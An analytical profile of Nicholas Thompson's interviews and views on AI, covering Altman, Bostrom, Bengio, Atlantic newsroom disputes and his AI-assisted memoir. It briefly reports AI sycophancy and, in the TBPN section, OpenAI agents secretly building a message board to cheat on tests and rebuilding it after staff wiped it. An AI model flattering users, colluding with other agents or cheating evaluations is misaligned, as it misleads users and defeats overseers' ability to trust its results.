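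Thompson and Altman next discussed business, inequality, why young people hate AI, and sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), an investigation in The New Yorker, explains that companies train models partly on human ratings, and that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model can therefore learn to favor agreement over honesty. A year before the interview, OpenAI had withdrawn a ChatGPT update because it praised users so lavishly, even for bad ideas. Thompson also asked Altman whether he regretted making AI so human-like. This is related to sycophancy because flattery means more from something that seems like a friend, and a friendly manner is part of what OpenAI sells.

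The most pointed question, which came late, was "Will you cooperate with Anthropic if they get to AGI first?" OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing" with it and start helping. This was meant to prevent a race in which everyone neglects safety. The promise applies only to a project that is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies.

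Thompson made an old promise specific by naming Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic largely out of concern about safety, so it is hard to imagine a more suitable beneficiary. If Altman would not help it, the clause means very little. Thompson's wording was easier on Altman than the charter's, though. Under the charter, OpenAI should step aside when a rival is close to AGI, which might mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman told Thompson that AGI had not arrived, which doesn't settle whether anyone is close. In September he told customers he expected OpenAI's new Astra model to invent things in a way that mattered, and called this "a very AGI-like thing", Axios reported.

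### Did the contract soften the questions?

Thompson's questions about safety give little sign that he wanted to protect OpenAI. He asked Altman about the gap between the power of AI and people's understanding of it, and he put versions of the same question to Bostrom in May and to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in June. A partner who wanted to protect the company would not have asked its chief executive a question he also asked the best-known people in the industry who worry about AI.

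The case is weaker on Altman himself. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, whose full headline also asks whether he can be trusted, appeared on April 6, about three weeks before the podcast. It was the most prominent recent article about him, and it ran in a magazine whose website Thompson used to edit. None of the episode's 17 chapter headings mentions it, though Thompson may have brought it up in passing. According to its description, the episode covers "AI's trustworthiness", which is a different subject from Altman's. In Geneva, Thompson had asked directly about a former director's complaints.

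The contract may be one reason for the difference. Another possible reason is that the podcast is about ideas, and the chapter headings for other guests are also more about arguments than conduct. Altman had also agreed to talk for nearly an hour in his own office, and interviewers tend to ask gentler questions of people they hope to interview again.

Thompson and Altman spent only two and a half minutes on publishing and media, even though OpenAI was in court against The New York Times and their companies would soon have to decide whether to renew their contract. The brevity may have been tactful, since Thompson could hardly negotiate in public. But listeners lost out, because few interviewers know more than he does about what OpenAI owes publishers.

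### Two guests who disagree about risk

Bostrom and Bengio both think AI could end in catastrophe, but they draw different conclusions. Bostrom, who made the danger famous with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, told Thompson that people should keep building AI anyway. His paper "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine, so a long delay would also lead to deaths. He recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

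Thompson spent about twelve minutes, a quarter of the episode, on the paper and the pause. The pause needs the most scrutiny, because it would come just when the technology was most valuable, and a company that stopped would have to trust its rivals to stop too. Bostrom's argument is based on the interests of people already alive. Anyone who gives equal weight to future generations, whom a catastrophe would prevent from existing, has a much stronger reason to wait.

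Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI research. By June 2026 he was more hopeful because of a project he calls Scientist AI. Developers train most chatbots to please users and most agents to achieve goals. Bengio wants a system trained only to understand the world and give honest probabilities. Such a system could act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the agent could not proceed if the risk was too high.

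Thompson pressed Bengio on practical obstacles, including how to police models whose developers have more money. This is a serious difficulty for the design, because a guardrail has to predict the effects of an action that a more capable system may have chosen for reasons the guardrail can't work out. They also discussed whether liability insurance could make safety profitable. An insurer will charge a reckless developer more if it can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened. On China, Bengio compared the situation to nuclear deterrence, where rivals coordinate because both are in danger. Thompson had made a similar argument in 2018.

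### The dispute at The Atlantic

On October 4, 2026, Tani reported in Semafor, a news site, that staff at the magazine were complaining about the guests on Thompson's podcast. They said he was undercutting the newsroom's own efforts, whether he meant to or not, by booking people as prominent as Altman. In a passage that Owens quotes, four people familiar with the matter described the podcast as a particular source of friction between Thompson and Goldberg, the editor-in-chief.

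The complaint is plausible. Altman gives a limited number of long interviews, and he has reason to prefer Thompson to The Atlantic's reporters. In May 2025 the magazine published an article adapted from the book *Empire of AI*, which drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the article described Altman as apparently trying to get around safety processes shortly before the board fired him. Altman might expect similar coverage if he gave an interview to one of the magazine's journalists.

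Owens, who writes a newsletter about the media business, defends Thompson. He points out that the company keeps the podcast's sponsorship revenue and that The Atlantic has gained subscribers and hired more journalists under Thompson and Goldberg. He thinks this record earns Thompson some leeway, and that employers must get used to staff who build a personal following. He also repeats what Thompson has said in several interviews, that Thompson has no influence over the newsroom and gets no warning of its biggest stories.

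Semafor reported that the staff were worried about competition for guests, which that last point doesn't address. Thompson can compete with the newsroom without giving it orders. He is now doing journalism from the commercial side, with a sponsor and without a newsroom editor, and Goldberg can't assign him a question or insist on a disclosure. An agreement to tell the newsroom about major bookings in advance might ease the rivalry, but it would also give the chief executive and the editor a reason to discuss coverage, which the separation of newsroom and business is meant to discourage.

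## Writing a book with AI, and his views on its promise and risks

Thompson also tests AI on his own work. His second book, *The Running Ground*, which Random House published on October 28, 2025, is a memoir about running, his father and five other runners. He spent five years on it, most of them while leading The Atlantic. Authors mostly work without the editors and fact-checkers that magazine writers rely on, and he wanted to find out how much of that help AI could give.

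In January 2025, before he had finished the book, Thompson explained his method on the technology podcast TechStuff, in *The Story* (2025). He was trying large language models on every part of the job except the writing, partly to learn what they did well and badly. He said AI would write "not one word" of the book.

### What he gave to AI and what he kept

One of the people he wrote about is Bobbi Gibb, the first woman to run the Boston Marathon and the mother of a high school friend. When he had about 3,000 words on her, he gave a model the draft and all his interviews with her. He asked whether he had made mistakes or been unfair, and whether she had said anything better than the lines he had quoted. The model found quotes worth adding.

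He used his father's diaries in a similar way. He told Long Lead in October 2025 that he would condense 50,000 words of material to 600 and ask AI whether the 600 misrepresented or contradicted anything in the 50,000. He put the diaries into NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of documents, and used Claude and ChatGPT only for less personal material. He compared AI to a research assistant who answers in 15 seconds instead of 15 hours.

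This worked because comparing a short text with a very long one is tedious for a person, and Thompson could check each suggestion by looking up the passage, so he could reject a bad one in a minute. But if the model found no contradictions in the diaries, it might still have missed one, and he would have had to reread them to find out.

Thompson said in January that the models did worse at catching factual errors. They were also poor at deciding where new material should go when he gave them the whole manuscript (with privacy settings on to keep it out of training data). By October he called AI "the best fact-checking tool we've ever had". Models had improved in between, but the October remark came in a string of superlatives and the January one came from a specific test, so the January remark is the better guide to how AI performed on the book.

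Thompson had written as many as eight profiles of runners and didn't know how many to keep or which to cut. He relied on his editor at Random House, rather than AI, for that decision. "You need someone who's human," he told Long Lead. The choice depended on what the book was for and how much a reader would put up with, which couldn't be settled by any passage in the notes.

He said he wrote every sentence himself because using AI would be "unethical and wrong and bad practice" and because it is "a crappy writer". Better models could remove only the second reason. He didn't explain the ethical objection, but an obvious one is that readers of a memoir expect the author's account in the author's own words.

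He draws the same line for the magazine. In August 2026, he said on the daily technology show TBPN (*SpaceX SPV Gone Wrong, Intel's Comeback, Dylan Field Joins*, 2026) that The Atlantic had a firm policy against writing with AI, but he said of using it for editing, thinking and research, "if you don't, you're crazy". The line is clear except in the middle, where an editor's suggestions often include words, and a writer who accepts a better phrase from a model has let it write a little of the piece.

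Thompson is more relaxed about using AI for his running. He uploads what he has eaten and how far he has run, and asks what he should eat before his next workout. He told TechStuff that AI is useful when it is better than the best person available and "the answer doesn't have to be one hundred percent accurate". Eating a little unnecessary protein because of a wrong answer does him no harm. The same test explains most of his choices with the book, where he could ignore a poor suggestion but could not take back an error in print.

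### What he hopes for

In the Long Lead interview he called AI "the best editorial tool we've ever had" and praised it for processing notes and searching archives. Of his hopes for AI, this one has the most support, because he had just used it that way to write a book.

He has said little about science beyond medicine. Soumoshree Mukherjee, summarizing a podcast interview for The American Bazaar around mid-2025, quotes him as saying that it would be "a huge plus" if doctors could work faster and more effectively. She adds that he thinks AI cannot replace empathy.

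His boldest hope is that AI might reduce inequality. In April 2025, in Masters of Scale's *From Signalgate to wild tariff swings*, he argued that AI would be much harder on white-collar workers than on blue-collar ones, and so "might end up being a great equalizer for income". If AI can do a lawyer's research but not a plumber's repairs, the lawyer's pay should fall relative to the plumber's. AI might also narrow the gap between rich cities and the countryside.

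The argument covers only differences in pay among workers. When software replaces a lawyer's labor, much of the saving may go to the firm's partners or the software's owners, and the plumber is no richer. Pay could become more equal among workers while workers as a group fall behind owners.

By August 2026 he had a newer, more tentative hope that AI might calm public debate. He told TBPN that social media pushes people to extremes because of how companies built the algorithms, whereas people move toward the center as they spend more time with AI. If AI takes over some of social media's role, publishers may have less reason to enrage people. He tried to solve the same problem with Speakeasy. The idea has some merit, since a chatbot doesn't need a furious crowd to hold someone's attention. But a chatbot that flatters its users could also confirm an extreme opinion in private, where nobody else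 will argue with it.

### What he meant by "obliterate us"

Right after praising AI as a tool, Thompson told Long Lead that it was "a force that could completely obliterate us". He was answering a question about journalism, and by "us" he meant the press, not humanity. He said AI could destroy publishers' business model and their relationship with readers, and could replicate what publishers do. The description of a December 2025 interview, I've Got Questions with Sinead Bovell's *AI Could Disrupt Media… or Reinvent It* (2025), also presents AI as both the greatest tool and the greatest threat to journalism.

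He has said much less in his own voice about people losing control of AI. In January 2025 he said that every now and then he stops and thinks, "wait, this is horrifying", and then carries on learning about it. In August 2026 he named talk of the apocalypse as one cause of public hostility to AI. He said tech companies had marketed themselves as possibly destroying humankind, which "probably wasn't the best marketing strategy ever". The joke leaves open whether he thinks the companies are wrong. He does not appear to have publicly given a probability of catastrophe or a date for AGI.

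Thompson said nine AI agents were running in the background during that interview, "doing all kinds of crazy stuff". Earlier in the same broadcast, the hosts had described how OpenAI's agents secretly built a message board to help one another cheat on tests, and rebuilt it within days after staff wiped it. Thompson's agents presumably had simpler tasks, but he didn't say what they were or how he checked the results.

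In January 2025 Thompson worried that someone in Macedonia with good prompts could produce a fake Atlantic. By August 2026 he thought AI could perfectly simulate both people and publications, and he was "kind of surprised it's not even worse". He told TBPN that some publications had accepted freelance articles from contributors who turned out to be AI inventions. He took comfort in readers' continued trust in established names, though that helps The Atlantic more than a new magazine that has yet to earn trust.

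Thompson also worries about concentrated power. When asked about the trillion-dollar technology companies in Masters of Scale's *Big Tech trends shaping 2025* in December 2024, he said that consolidation was "definitely not a good thing", but that network effects made it inevitable. In April 2025 he accused Elon Musk of rigging the algorithm of X, formerly Twitter, to make himself its most influential voice. Musk was then merging X with his AI company, and Thompson guessed that the AI company had already taken everything people had posted, including their private messages. He had deleted many of his tweets, largely to make it harder to train a system to sound like him.

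Thompson is also concerned about people relying on digital companions instead of human ones, according to the notes to Werdelin and Utley's podcast episode *What AI Can't Replace* (May 2025). He had felt drawn to one himself, a chatbot he used as a personality coach and lost when it reset. The notes also mention "cognitive offloading", or handing mental work to a machine and perhaps losing the ability to do it. He recommends continuing to practice skills such as deep focus without the machine, and he thinks people who do so will also use AI better.

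### Laws, China and a pause

EqualAI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI, interviewed Thompson for its podcast, *In AI We Trust?* The episode summary, *Nicholas Thompson, CEO of The Atlantic, on Leading The Atlantic*, mentions his "wish list of AI policies and regulations" but does not list its items. Other interviews give a partial idea of what he wants.

His clearest position is on China. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that AI would soon surpass the best human minds. Thompson found it ten times as insightful and ten times as alienating as most of what he read. He told TechStuff that the dangerous part was the inference that the United States must keep AI from China because whoever controls AI will control the world. He thought this reasoning had encouraged aggressive policies that he considered bad, though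 most people considered them good. He and Ian Bremmer had opposed the same kind of isolation in their 2018 essay.

He also thought fear of China had helped defeat SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Thompson called the bill "the most systematic attempt at regulation" and plainly regretted how the argument had gone, though he did not endorse the bill. Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, saying the bill singled out models by size and cost without regard to how people used them.

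According to Mukherjee, Thompson opposed a federal proposal to stop states from making their own AI laws for ten years as too inflexible. The Senate had overwhelmingly defeated the idea by the start of July 2025, when Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) discussed the vote on a Lawfare podcast. Mukherjee's article also praises the European Union's AI Act for balancing innovation and safety, but it isn't clear whether that is Thompson's view or her own.

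Thompson's doubts about who would write a federal AI law give him a good reason to want the states to keep their powers. In April 2025 he said the country would have to make "huge choices" on AI within four years. He respected several of President Trump's AI advisers, including Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios, but feared that Trump would decide based on his ego or his supporters' financial interests.

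Thompson does not appear to have taken a public position on pausing AI development. The closest is his remark to TechStuff that people who refuse to use AI are behaving like King Canute, because "it's not going to go away just because you find it scary". He added that they will only miss the chance to shape it. (In the usual telling, Canute knew he could not stop the tide and sat by the sea to show this to his courtiers.) This argument applies to individuals who abstain, but not to governments, which could enforce a pause if they agreed on one.

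Thompson does not appear to have taken a side in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the use of its AI. Mounk describes the dispute in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* as a fight over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In April 2025, Thompson said that institutions should stand up to the administration when it attacks their core values. That suggests some sympathy for Anthropic, but he was talking mainly about law firms and universities.

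### Is he a techno-enthusiast?

TechStuff described Thompson's worldview as "techno-enthusiasm". He calls it "tech enthusiasm", the belief that technology is amazing and makes life better over the long run. He distinguishes this from the pure optimism of WIRED's early years, which suited the industry when its companies were underdogs but less so once they dominated the world.

His habits fit the label. In January 2025 he was asking chatbots questions, and by August 2026 he had agents working while he talked. But he tries hard to keep his children off their phones. He also told TechStuff that he admired the novelist David Foster Wallace's warning about being alone with screens supplied by people who want our money and don't love us. Wallace recommended low doses, and Thompson said he would probably choose medium ones.

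Thompson is enthusiastic about AI tools but distrusts many of the people who sell them. In October 2025 he said AI companies had taken publishers' work "in the middle of the night" and lied about it. His position is consistent, though a critic could reply that each new user strengthens the companies he complains about.

Thompson told Long Lead that people who haven't studied AI think it "sucks", while those who have put in the time find it amazing but frightening. He puts himself in the second group. This division is too flattering to enthusiasts, because some of the industry's sharpest critics have studied AI for decades, and he has interviewed a few of them. His faith in the long run also has a gap, because the fact that past technologies mostly made people better off can't show that the next one will, least of all if the danger is an accident from which nobody recovers.

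### How his forecasts have fared

In July 2024 Thompson told The Verge that AI was "coming quickly", and he was broadly right. That December he was less sure it would make money. He told Masters of Scale that companies were buying Nvidia's chips as though AI would bring in $600 billion, when it was bringing in about $100 billion. He said they would stop buying if the gap persisted, though he expected them to find enormous benefits first. They have not stopped, but it is still unclear whether they will earn the money back.

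He declined to predict whether OpenAI would still lead Google two years later, but noted that its advantage was shrinking every six months. OpenAI now shares the lead with Google and Anthropic. He also singled out Anthropic as the company to watch. He was impressed that it had kept to its founding principles, and was "extremely interested in whether Anthropic goes through a big shift". Its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon tested those principles.

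Thompson was too confident about AI's limits as a writer. In January 2025 he saw "no indication whatsoever" that it could write with style or voice, yet the fake freelancers he mentioned nineteen months later had fooled working editors. He was more convincing about reporting. Aschenbrenner had told him that serious publications had about three years before AI could copy them, and Thompson replied that no bot would get Ukrainian fighters to talk honestly on the phone. Those three years are not up, but so far Thompson has been right.

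He has become somewhat less alarmed about The Atlantic. In December 2024 he thought no media company was fully resilient if AI kept improving at the same rate. By October 2025 he called the magazine's editorial strategy "maximally resilient to AI" because it depended on human reporting and writers whom readers knew by name. Partly as a hedge, the magazine now prints twelve issues a year instead of ten. He told TBPN that one attraction of print was that it would survive even if the web went "to total slop".

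He also told TBPN that public feeling about AI moved in waves and was falling, but would probably rise again. He didn't say when, and four months later it is too early to judge the prediction.
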